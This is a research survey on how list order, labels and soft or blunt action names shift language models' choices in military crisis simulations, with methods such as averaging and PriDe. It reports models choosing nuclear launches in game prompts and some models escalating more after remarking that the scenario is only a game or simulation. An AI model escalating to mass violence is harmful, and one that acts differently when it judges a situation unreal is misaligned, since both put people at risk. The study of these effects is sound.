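The choices in a full simulation are not separate runs, because every turn builds on the turns before it. If a model orders a limited strike on turn 3 and the war then continues until turn 14, the record may contain twelve strikes, even though the list's order might have influenced only the first one.

A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If each simulation has m turns and the correlation between turns in the same simulation is ρ, then

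number of equivalent independent runs = number of turns ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Ten simulations of 14 turns give 140 turns, but if turns within a simulation have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only about as much information as 29 independent runs. If the worked example had used 140 such turns in each order, a test accounting for this correlation would have given a p-value close to the 0.27 calculated for 30 runs. A test that treated the turns as independent would have given about 0.0004.

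The same problem affects published simulations. Payne's 329 turns come from 21 games. Rivera and colleagues have 1,120 nation-days for each model and scenario, but these come from only ten simulations, and the eight nations in each react to the same events. They acknowledge that their margins of error for day-to-day changes ignore correlations between actions, so those margins may be too narrow.

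To test for order effects in full simulations, the researcher should assign one order to each simulation, give each simulation a single score and compare the scores between orders. A permutation test works well for this comparison because it randomly reassigns the orders to the finished simulations thousands of times and counts how often the difference in scores between orders is at least as large as the one observed.

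Runs of a frozen decision don't have this problem, provided each one starts in a new conversation. But 400 runs of one decision are evidence about that decision only. A general conclusion about a model or a list requires many decisions, and each should count once. Jensen and colleagues do this by giving every scenario equal weight, even though some produced more prompts than others.

A simulation can also draw a new order on every turn. This prevents any action from having a lasting advantage from its position, but it can't show how a fixed order would have affected the outcome. The researcher needs separate groups of simulations to measure that, each with its own fixed order.

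## Correcting for order and label effects

For most crisis simulations, the best correction is to vary the order of the list and average the results. This works with any model and doesn't require access to its probabilities, while the other remedies either assume more about the bias or change the task. But if the model has no preference among the actions, averaging can't create one.

| Remedy | What it removes | Extra cost | What it requires |
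|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orders | Any action's average advantage from its line or letter | None for overall rates, several calls for a single decision | Actions that keep their meaning in any order |
| Dividing out the letter preference (PriDe) | A preference that is the same in every decision | A few decisions repeated in every rotation | The probability of every option |
| Answering with the action's name | Label bias | Very little | Names that are easy to tell apart |
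| Reasoning first | Sometimes much of the bias, sometimes none | Longer answers | A test on the actual list |
| Warning the model | Nothing, in the one test described here | Almost none | – |
| Training on reordered lists | A little order sensitivity | Retraining | The model's weights |
| Processing each option separately (tree attention) | All order sensitivity | Very little | Control over the model's internals |
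| Free-form moves | Every effect of the printed list | Coding each move | A reliable coding scheme |

### Averaging over orders

The researcher presents the same decision in several orders, notes the probability of the letter that marks a given action in each, and takes the mean. In a simplified version of the formula that Zheng and colleagues use,

averaged probability of an action = (1/m) × Σₛ P(letter that marks the action in order s)

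where m is the number of orders and the sum runs over all of them. Covering every possible order of n actions takes n! calls, while rotating the list takes only n. For five actions, that is 5 calls instead of 120.

A simulation that samples its answers can get the same averages without extra calls. If it draws a random order each time and takes one answer, each action's overall chance of being chosen equals its averaged probability. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options this way on every run. Extra calls are useful when a researcher wants precise probabilities for one decision, or when a tool has to give a single stable recommendation.

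Some methods produce a single recommendation by taking a majority vote across different orders of the options, but voting distorts how often each action is chosen. Suppose a model chooses a strike in 22 percent of its answers. A simulation that asks nine times and strikes only when most of the answers choose it will strike about 3 percent of the time. A study of how often a model escalates should average the answers instead.

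Averaging over more orders makes the recommendation more stable, but each added order helps less. Liu and colleagues tested averaging on a small decision model and measured the gap between its average and worst-case accuracy over seven datasets. The gap was 10.4 points with one order, 7.0 with two, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight, so each doubling removed about 30 percent of the remaining gap. On MMLU-Pro, eight random orders left a gap of 7.8 points and a full set of rotations left 8.7, which also suggests that rotation preserves some bias. Scoring each option alone and then averaging over a shortlist closed the gap completely but used 14 to 32 times as many tokens.

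When the scenario is long, most of the computation goes into processing it again for every order. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes a form of voting that reduces this by processing the question once and reusing the result for each order. This only works if the list comes after the scenario, because a model's processing of any passage depends on the text before it. In Rivera and colleagues' prompt, the list comes before the record of past events, so the model would have to process that whole record again for each new order.

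### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", to avoid repeating every decision in several orders. It treats the probability of a letter as a product, rescaled so that the letters add up to one:

observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the action it marks

The preference for the letter is the prior, which also includes any preference for the line. PriDe has four steps:

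1. Take a small share of the decisions, typically 5 percent, and present each one in every rotation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities over the rotations. Every action has carried every letter once, so the actions contribute equally to each letter's average, and any remaining difference comes from the letters.
3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that add up to one, then average them over the sampled decisions. The result is the prior.
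4. Present every other decision once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

With four options, this takes about 1.15 calls per decision instead of 4.

In an invented example with two options, the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.60 when A labels "strike" and 0.70 when A labels "negotiate".

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| "Strike" listed first | 0.60 (strike) | 0.40 (negotiate) |
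| "Negotiate" listed first | 0.70 (negotiate) | 0.30 (strike) |
| Average of the logarithms, converted back | 0.648 | 0.346 |
| Prior, after rescaling | 0.652 | 0.348 |

Dividing the first row by the prior gives 0.921 for the strike and 1.148 for negotiation. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a strike probability of 0.921 ÷ (0.921 + 1.148), or about 0.445. Plain averaging gives (0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.45, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

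The choice between averaging and PriDe matters more when the label bias is strong. If the model gives label A a probability of 0.95 when A marks the strike and 0.90 when A marks negotiation, averaging puts the strike at 0.525 and PriDe puts it at 0.592. A strong bias pushes the average towards an even split, which PriDe is designed to correct. The PriDe estimate is better only if the bias multiplies the preferences as the formula assumes.

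A researcher can't test whether preferences for letters and actions are independent with only two options, because the formula fits any pair of probabilities perfectly. With three or more, the researcher can correct each rotation separately and compare the results. If an action's corrected probability still varies clearly between rotations, the preferences aren't independent.

There are several reasons to expect this in a crisis list. Reordering a ladder can change how severe its actions seem. An action may also seem milder when listed directly below a nuclear strike than below an offer of talks. And PriDe applies the same prior to every decision, although the bias may differ between the first and last turns of a simulation.

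The evidence for PriDe is mixed. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 20 older models and found that it reduced bias more than averaging did when few extra calls were allowed. Their estimate of the prior was stable whether they used 2 or 20 percent of the questions, but they recommend estimating it again when the subject changes. When Liu and colleagues applied PriDe to positions instead of letters, the accuracy gap widened from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Most of the increase came from three small datasets with long lists, where the 5 percent of questions used to estimate the prior amounted to only 10 or 15. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prior was too noisy and that most of the model's order sensitivity was specific to each question. A simulation with 30 actions and a few dozen decisions could easily have both problems.

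Results can also differ between tasks for the same model. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who did not develop PriDe, had Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of answers in both orders. PriDe raised the share of pairs for which the model chose the same answer both times from 25 to 46 percent on one benchmark, but lowered it from 35 to 16 percent on another.

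Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities of their answers. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt and used each option's share as an estimate. That is expensive, and a share of 60 percent from 100 answers has a margin of error of about 10 points. PriDe also needs the logarithm of each share, which is undefined if the model never chose "Nuclear attack" in one of the rotations. Averaging the counts works even when some are zero, so it is the better method when probabilities are unavailable. It also suits models that reason before answering, since the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

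### When averaging produces equal shares

Suppose a model always picks the first option listed. If Jensen and colleagues' five escalation options are shuffled each time, it picks each one 20 percent of the time. It therefore picks one of the two nuclear options 40 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the most nuclear-prone model in their study. Its choices reflect only the order of the list, but a reader could conclude that it is unusually aggressive or indifferent between peace and nuclear war.

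In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), many models seemed to be answering "Yes" because they were choosing the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers of 11 out of 13 models looked random.

Averaging also moved the census answers in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues toward an even split. On 19 of the 25 questions, even GPT-4's averaged answers were closer to an even split than to the US population's answers. If a model's shares are nearly equal in every crisis, however much the stakes differ, bias is a more likely explanation than indifference between the actions.

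Flip rates help distinguish these cases. The invented models below choose between a strike and talks, and each chooses the strike half the time on average.

| Model | Average strike rate | Two runs in the same order disagree | Two runs in different orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first line | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always strikes in half the scenarios and never in the others | 50% | 0% | 0% |

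Only the last model has preferences that depend on the crisis. A study should therefore report both flip rates beside the average. If there are only a few orders, it should also report the strike rate in each one.

A model's average rate doesn't show how much its answers vary between runs. In Jensen and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the highest rates of nuclear threats and use, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it chose a non-nuclear option in at least one other run. Much of its high rate therefore came from prompts it answered inconsistently, whether because of option order or chance.

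### Names, reasoning and warnings

Zheng and colleagues advise against replacing letters with the options' own words on exams, because doing so usually made models less accurate. But they attribute the drop in accuracy to comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, which isn't necessary with a chat model that can write out an action's name.

If the model answers with an action's name instead of a letter, the researcher still has to vary the order. The model also has to write out the name, so any tendency to avoid the word "nuclear" could affect the choice more directly than it would with letters.

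Reasoning before choosing can make a model much more consistent across orders on some tasks, but not necessarily more accurate. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason before it compared two answers, it made the same choice in both orders on 68 percent of pairs in one benchmark, up from 25 percent, and on 49 percent in another, up from 35 percent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its answers also became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 27 to 25 percent.

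Yet Buchanan and Foster found that the position bias of Llama 3.1 8B grew when the model explained its choice between investments. This may be because reasoning can often identify the better of two answers, while a choice between risk and return may stay close however long the model reasons. The favorable results for extended reasoning in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* all come from questions with correct answers. Reasoning is worth trying with a list of crisis actions, but the order should still be varied.

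Warning the model about the bias is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has the weakest supporting evidence. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a warning made gpt-3.5-turbo slightly more biased. A current model might follow the instruction better, but the warning doesn't identify the direction of the bias, so the model could also overcorrect.

### Training against order sensitivity

Training can make a decision tool more reliable, but it doesn't measure an existing model's preferences, because the retrained model may choose differently for other reasons. Liu and colleagues compared several approaches on a 1.7-billion-parameter decision model they had trained on 891,107 examples. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

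| Version | Average accuracy | Gap to worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Two passes through the data, with new orders | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Four passes, with new orders | 67.7% | 9.5 points |
| Four passes, with the same orders | 67.1% | 14.2 points |
| Tree attention added without retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

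Four training passes with new list orders barely improved on the original model, but did much better than four passes with the same orders. Seeing new orders therefore seems to help, but repeating the data probably caused overfitting, which cancelled most of the benefit. On the three datasets unlike the training data, four passes with new orders lowered average accuracy from 59.5 to 57.1 percent.

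A language model normally processes a list as one sequence, so every option above "Blockade the port" influences how the model processes that option. With tree attention, the model processes each option together with the scenario but without the other options, and as if each one stood at the same place in the text. Changing the order therefore can't change the result, even though the last step, which picks the answer, uses all the options.

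The model still needs only one call per decision, but each training step took about 20 percent longer. The link to the scenario seems essential. When the model processed the options without the scenario, order sensitivity also disappeared, but average accuracy dropped to 60.5 percent.

The main obstacle to using tree attention in crisis simulations is that it changes the model's internal calculations, so researchers can't add it to a commercial model like GPT-6.2 Astra from outside. Liu and colleagues tested it only on decision models that answer without writing any reasoning. If each option keeps a printed letter, the letter could still influence the choice. Tree attention would also remove the information about severity that the order of an escalation ladder gives, as shuffling does.

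Zheng, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train chat models for consistency. They presented each exam question's options in all four rotations and in the reverse of the original order. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another when its choice matched the most common choice across the five orders. When choosing between two answers, it earned the second reward for making the same choice in both orders.

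Training with a reward for consistency raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on one benchmark from 68 to 88 percent when the model reasoned before comparing answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning without that reward reached 81 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the reward. The trained model was still sensitive to position. On JudgeBench, another set of paired answers, it made the same choice 79 percent of the time when only the labels changed, but 46 percent when only the order changed.

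A list of crisis actions has no correct answers to reward. If training rewarded only consistency, a model could get a perfect score by choosing "Wait" in every crisis. Anyone using this method would first have to decide which moves count as good, and the trained model would partly reflect that decision.

### Moves without a list

If the model writes its own move instead of choosing from a list, option order and labels cannot affect the move. The difficulty is then in classifying it, because someone has to decide whether "move the fleet closer and issue a warning" counts as a threat, a use of force or something else.

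Jensen and colleagues tested a "None of the above" option. In 40 of 136 answers, models rejected the listed options and proposed their own. Two of the researchers, who had written the scenarios, independently matched each proposal to the closest listed option. In 28 cases, at least one of them picked that model's most frequent choice in the main experiment, but both did so in only 20. Many proposals were hard to match to a single option because they combined several or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve.

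A language model can do the coding faster, but it would usually choose each category from a list, which can bring back order effects. The researcher should shuffle the categories too and check a sample by hand.

Free-form answers are also sensitive to the rest of the prompt. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. They scored how much pairs of answers differed in meaning, where 0 means identical and about 1 means unrelated. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference.

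At a temperature of 1, all five models scored well above that level when they answered the same prompt repeatedly. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, one answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the other recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defenses and permitting crews to use non-lethal force. Both also called for talks through the United Nations.

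The researchers then wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and set the temperature to 0 for the four OpenAI models. The answers still differed more than equivalent answers should, about as much as repeated answers to one prompt do at a temperature of 0.2. The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger by stating that equivalent prompts can produce more inconsistency than sampling does. At a temperature of 1, sampling produced significantly more inconsistency than rewording the prompt did. Still, removing the list clearly doesn't remove sensitivity to the prompt.

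The score also measures only how different two answers are, not which is more aggressive, so a researcher who wants to know how often models escalate still has to code the moves by how aggressive they are.

No one knows how much the list itself affects escalation. League and Dawson have proposed an experiment that would compare choosing from a list with free-form moves, and assigned goals with goals the model sets for itself, using one scenario and one fixed version of a model. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. If the runs with a list also presented the actions in several orders, the experiment could show whether removing the list changes the results more than reordering it does.

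## What is known about soft and blunt names for the same action

No published experiment seems to have changed only the names of the actions listed in a crisis prompt. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne reports runs with different action names. It is therefore unknown whether a model would order more air strikes from a list that calls them "Kinetic response" than from one that calls them "Bomb the bases".

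Some experiments come closer than others. From the nearest to the farthest:

1. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, replaced the names of two actions in a simple game with words that have no moral meaning.
2. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did the same in a similar game but also changed the story around it.
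3. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* compares a nuclear list in English with translations into three other languages.
4. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, kept the name of the nuclear option and added a sentence about the harm.
5. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed the meaning of moral scenarios with very few words, and collected ratings instead of choices.

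The two nuclear experiments rank below the simple games because they change much more than a name.

### Four predictions

There are at least four reasonable predictions about how a soft or blunt name would affect a model's choice in the earlier example of air strikes with about 200 dead.

| Prediction | Name chosen more often | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Soft names hide the harm | Soft | The gap shrinks when the list states the deaths |
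| Blunt names trigger trained avoidance | Soft | The gap remains when the list states the deaths |
| Capable models see through both | Neither | The gap is smaller in stronger models |
| Blunt names reveal that this is a test | Either | The model's reasoning mentions a test or a game |

According to the first prediction, "kinetic response" brings few associations with death into the model's reasoning, so the model gives the harm too little weight. According to the second, a model might avoid words like "bomb" whatever they stand for, because such words probably appear often when developers train models not to help with violence. Both predict that models will favor the soft name, but they call for different remedies. Stating the casualties beside each name should help if the name hides the harm, but not if the model is reacting to the word itself.

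If capable models choose an action by its stated consequences, whether its name is soft or blunt, a designer can worry less about names and more about descriptions.

The fourth prediction could go either way. A list with "Nuke the capital" next to "Open talks" looks more like a test of the model's ethics than a request for real military advice. A model that treats the list as a possible safety test may escalate less, while one that treats it as a game may escalate more freely because nobody can die.

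These effects can also occur together and partly cancel out, so finding no difference between two names wouldn't prove that a model was unaffected by the wording.

### What names do to people

The first prediction comes from research on people. The psychologist Albert Bandura described euphemistic labeling as one of the ways people disengage their moral standards from the harm they do. In *Controlling the Narrative* (2021), Walker and colleagues found that Americans judged an act more favorably when it was called "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". Describing the act in detail reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

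*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) came closer to the test that is missing for models. Each of 567 people chose between keeping 50 cents and letting a stranger have it. The instructions differed between groups in one word. Some people chose whether to "steal" the money, others whether to "take" it, and others whether to "boost" the stranger. Everyone in the analysis had correctly answered questions about who would get the money.

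Under "steal", 29.5 percent let the stranger have the money, compared with 5 percent under "boost". The study's regression results imply about 15 percent under "take". "Steal" differed clearly from all five other words, while most of the milder words didn't differ clearly from each other. So the effect seems to come more from a harsh word putting people off than from soft words tempting them. Even this test doesn't fully isolate harshness, because "steal" also suggests that the money already belonged to the stranger.

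People can also show moral restraint without using moral language. John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) is a history of 1950s wargames at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. It describes players who held back from using nuclear weapons without discussing the choice in moral terms.

*Playing with words* (2021) mentions that people's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma changed when the options read "I cooperate" and "I cheat". Researchers have also given this game to models, but none of the evidence above shows that models react to names as people do.

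### When "Cooperate" becomes "Circle"

In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

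Four open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves and answered without reasoning first. The researchers removed the name of the game, then rescaled the payoffs, and finally renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" without changing anything else. The table shows how often the first player chose the cooperative action, averaged over three to five runs.

| Model | "Cooperate" and "Defect" | "Circle" and "Square" |
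|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 47% |

These large effects occurred even though the prompt stated every payoff. Their exact size is uncertain because results with the new names varied a lot between runs. When the models always gave their most probable answer, Qwen2.5 32B's cooperation fell to 8 percent, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B still cooperated in every round.

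Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action Llama 3 8B leaned toward at each of its 32 layers, the successive stages of its computation. With the original names, it leaned toward defecting through most of the layers, then swung sharply toward cooperation in the last few, though the final layer partly reversed the swing. With "Circle" and "Square", the late swing disappeared. The swing with the original names was already present in the base model, before any training to follow instructions. If words like "nuclear" work in a similar way, a model's avoidance of them could come partly from training on ordinary text and not only from safety training.

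The experiment shows that a name can affect a choice when the consequences are clearly visible, at least in models from 2024 that answer immediately. It doesn't test soft and blunt names, because "Circle" removes the action's meaning instead of softening it as a euphemism would.

The names had less effect when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the original names, Llama 3 70B went from always cooperating to almost always defecting, and the two Qwen models also moved toward defection. But this prompt also said that mutual defection was the game's equilibrium, so the models may have followed that hint instead of working it out from the payoffs. The result therefore may not show that capable models disregard the names.

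### A pleasant name on a harmful action

Ong's experiment gives a selfish action a pleasant name. In the normal version of the game, each prisoner gets one year if both cooperate. In the flipped version, the two actions swap names, so "cooperate" means the selfish choice, which lets a player go free while the other serves five years. The prompt lists every prison sentence in both versions.

GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo, a smaller open model, each made their first move 20 times in every version. When the prompt called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma, both always chose "cooperate", whether that word named the generous action or the selfish one. The table shows how often they chose "defect" when the prompt didn't name the game, and how often they chose "Y" when that letter replaced "defect".

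| Model | "Defect", normal | "Defect", flipped | "Y", normal | "Y", flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 0% | 70% | 25% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% | 35% | 5% | 100% |
| Mistral Nemo, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | 10% | 15% | 11% | 75% |

A model that chooses actions for their cooperative outcome should switch actions when the payoffs are flipped. Both models mostly switched when the actions were named with letters, but Mistral Nemo hardly did when they were named with words. Reasoning helped GPT-4o with letters and hurt it with words. Ong found that GPT-4o recognized the prisoner's dilemma from the description and then reasoned partly from the usual rules instead of the ones in the prompt.

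This fits the prediction that a soft name can hide harm, and it shows that reasoning doesn't always help a model recognize the harm. But "cooperate" has a fixed role in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is very widely discussed, and "Kinetic response" has no comparable history, so the result may not apply to it. The neutral version also replaced prisoners with players and years in prison with dollars, so the action names may not explain the whole difference.

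The way a prompt states the consequences can also affect which action a model chooses. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios made models' choices more self-interested. Averaged over 14 models, the share of choices that were best for everyone fell by 10.6 percentage points. This is another reason to keep an action's description fixed when renaming it.

### One nuclear list in four languages

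In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent asked nine models to choose the last move in the frozen contest described above. The contest's scale runs from 0 to 10, and level 10 is a nuclear launch that wins immediately and leaves the opponent unable to retaliate. The prompt says that the nation's leaders expect to win and never mentions civilians or ethics.

In the three scenarios, the nation is losing (10 percent of the resource against 55), level (30 percent each) or winning (55 percent against 10). Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. The table shows the percentage of runs with a nuclear launch, first in English and then in Japanese.

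| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 → 97 | 88 → 97 | 79 → 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
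| Qwen3-Max | 100 → 93 | 100 → 87 | 100 → 97 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 → 93 | 83 → 93 | 100 → 87 |

The last five models launched in most or nearly all runs in every language, even though the option was bluntly named "Nuclear launch". This is evidence against strong trained avoidance, at least when the prompt presents the decision as a game. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, especially Claude Sonnet. The direct question removed both the game and the list, so the effect of the word "nuclear" can't be isolated from these refusals.

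Other languages didn't always make the models more careful. In the winning scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in none of the French runs and 17 percent of the Portuguese ones. Gemini Pro launched in every run in both languages, compared with 53 percent in English.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning mattered more. Claude Sonnet replayed the winning scenario with an instruction to do all its reasoning in English or in Japanese.

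| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning clearly had the larger effect. But the 37 percent is almost the same as the 40 percent for the plain English prompt, so Japanese reasoning looks restrained mainly because of the jump noted earlier, when the prompt required reasoning in English. Touchent attributes that jump to the instruction pushing the model to look harder for the winning strategy. This explanation is plausible but untested.

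Claude Sonnet's written reasoning fits the idea that harm affects the choice only if the model considers it. The model used moral words such as "civilians" or "genocide" in 13 of the 30 English runs of the winning scenario. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. However, Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers. The model also produces its reasoning and its decision together, so the words may not have caused the restraint.

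There are several reasons why this isn't a clean wording test:

- Translation changed the whole prompt, including the rules, the history and the instructions, and not just the action names.
- The comparison is between languages. Nobody measured whether the Japanese name for a nuclear launch is blunter than the English one.
- Claude Opus 4.6 produced the translations, and the Claude models showed the effect most consistently. Subtle choices in the translation could have contributed, though Gemini Pro also became more restrained in Japanese.
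- With an English prompt, changing the language of the reasoning moved the launch rate by 56 points while every action kept the same name.

### Naming the harm in Civilization V

Chen and colleagues studied models playing Civilization V, a strategy computer game in which nuclear weapons are one of many options late in the game. The model controls their use indirectly, by setting a value from 0, which forbids it, to 100, which always allows it when the game's tactical conditions are met. The default is 50.

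The researchers collected 130 moments at which a model had raised this value by at least 10 points or set it to 80 or more. They had 13 models replay each decision three times in each of eight versions of the prompt, for a total of 40,204 decisions. The versions combined three changes:

- a request to consider the ethical impact, with the warning that nuclear weapons "can cause catastrophic and indiscriminate harm to civilian populations"
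- the removal of the reasons the previous player had written down
- a statement that this was not a game and that the model's actions had real-world effects

With the original prompt, the value rose by an average of 0.4 to 7.4 points, depending on the model. Naming the harm lowered it by 9.5 points on average, enough to turn the typical increase into a decrease. Removing the earlier reasons lowered it by 7.1 points, and making both changes had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Telling the models that this was not a game made no clear difference by itself.

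Chen and colleagues conclude that no version reliably eliminated escalation. This standard is strict, because a version fails if the value still rises in even one episode. But the warning barely changed the behavior of Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7, so the failures were not limited to rare exceptions.

When the warning did work, the models may have been following an instruction more than responding to the harm. Ethical language appeared in less than 1 percent of the reasoning without the warning and in 29 percent with it. From a sample of 880 pieces of reasoning with ethical language, the researchers estimated that the model treated the warning as an order or a constraint on its decision in 81 percent of such reasoning and cited collateral damage in only 2.4 percent. A general request to consider ethics had little effect in a pilot study, so the specific sentence about nuclear weapons seems to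 have mattered. But it might have worked mainly by making clear what the researchers wanted.

The results also give some support to the fourth prediction. With the warning, the share of reasoning that described the situation as a game or simulation rose from 2.3 to 12.1 percent. In the 880 examples, models that used this as an argument set the value 12.7 points higher on average. Naming a harm can therefore prompt some models to point out that it isn't real. The models were right that Civilization V is a game, and saying so isn't the same as suspecting a safety test.

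Telling a model that the situation was real could make a warning less effective. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning alone lowered the value by 22.5 points, but the warning combined with a statement that this was not a game lowered it by only 3.1 points.

The nuclear setting had the same name, "use-nuke", in all eight versions, so the study can't show what effect a softer name would have had. The framing sentences that Jensen and colleagues added also mentioned a nuclear strike, but they made three models choose nuclear options more often, perhaps because they described a threat to the state's survival as well. A blunt mention of nuclear weapons can therefore accompany more or less restraint, depending on the instructions or threats in the rest of the sentence.

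Emotionally charged context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent even when it adds no relevant facts, according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). But that text surrounds the decision and isn't part of an option's name.

### Nearly the same words, a different meaning

Schröder and colleagues tested the reverse of a euphemism by changing the act while keeping most of the words. They slightly altered 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. A group of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each.

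| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| "Executed" a squad of surrendering enemy troops → "laid off" | −2.5 → 0.0 | −4.0 → −3.6 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigned to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners → "rightfully" | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Set traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

On average, ratings changed by 2.20 points for people, 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. The instructions warned that some wording would be surprising and was not a mistake.

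Schröder and colleagues conclude that these models respond more to similarity in wording than to similarity in meaning. If so, a euphemism that replaces most of the words should affect them strongly. But changing "executed" to "laid off" barely improved GPT-4o mini's rating, perhaps because "surrendering enemy troops" was enough to suggest an atrocity. In a crisis list, a soft name above a description full of deaths might have little effect too. Both readings are based on results from old models that gave ratings without choosing an action.

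Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, argues for trained avoidance. Six models rated the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages. Some scenarios named the failure of public institutions directly, and others only implied it. Ratings varied more between languages in the implicit scenarios than in unrelated control scenarios, but the variation in the explicit scenarios was not clearly different from that in the controls. Powdthavee suggests that explicit keywords trigger the same trained response in every language.

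The evidence that blunt wording affects models' responses is weak. The direct comparison between explicit and implicit scenarios wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086), and the explicit versions also gave the models more information about what had gone wrong. More importantly for an action list, the average ratings were about the same in both. If blunt words made models avoid an act, the explicit scenarios should have received lower ratings.

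## Testing whether the wording of an action changes the choice

To find out whether a soft name changes the choice by hiding harm or through its tone, a researcher can test soft and blunt names, each with and without a statement of the consequences. The rest of the setup is the same as in an order test.

### Writing the names

Each action in the test needs a soft, a plain and a blunt name. These are invented examples:

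| Soft | Plain | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Launch kinetic response | Launch air strikes | Launch bombing raids |
| Impose maritime quarantine | Impose naval blockade | Impose port siege |
| Offer constructive engagement | Offer direct talks | Offer to haggle |

Testing a plain name alongside a euphemism and a blunt name shows which of those two causes a difference in responses. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) describes an experiment in which 1,223 people read about the same practices under one of four names. "Enhanced interrogation", "harsh interrogation" and "interrogation" had similar effects, and only "torture" drew more negative reactions. If the experiment had compared only "torture" and "enhanced interrogation", the researchers could have attributed the difference to the euphemism when it came from the word "torture".

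The names in each row have the same first word and the same number of words. Models read tokens, so the token counts should match too. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) chose their word pairs with similar care in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, a study of people's brain responses. They had 32 people pick the softer word in each of 20 pairs, and kept the pairs on which people agreed, 18 on average. They also used a language model to check that the soft and direct words were about equally predictable in context.

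Even careful matching can't rule out a bias toward particular words. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models favored the answer "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and gave less weight to "rather important", regardless of meaning. Testing two or three soft names and as many blunt ones therefore gives better evidence than testing a single pair.

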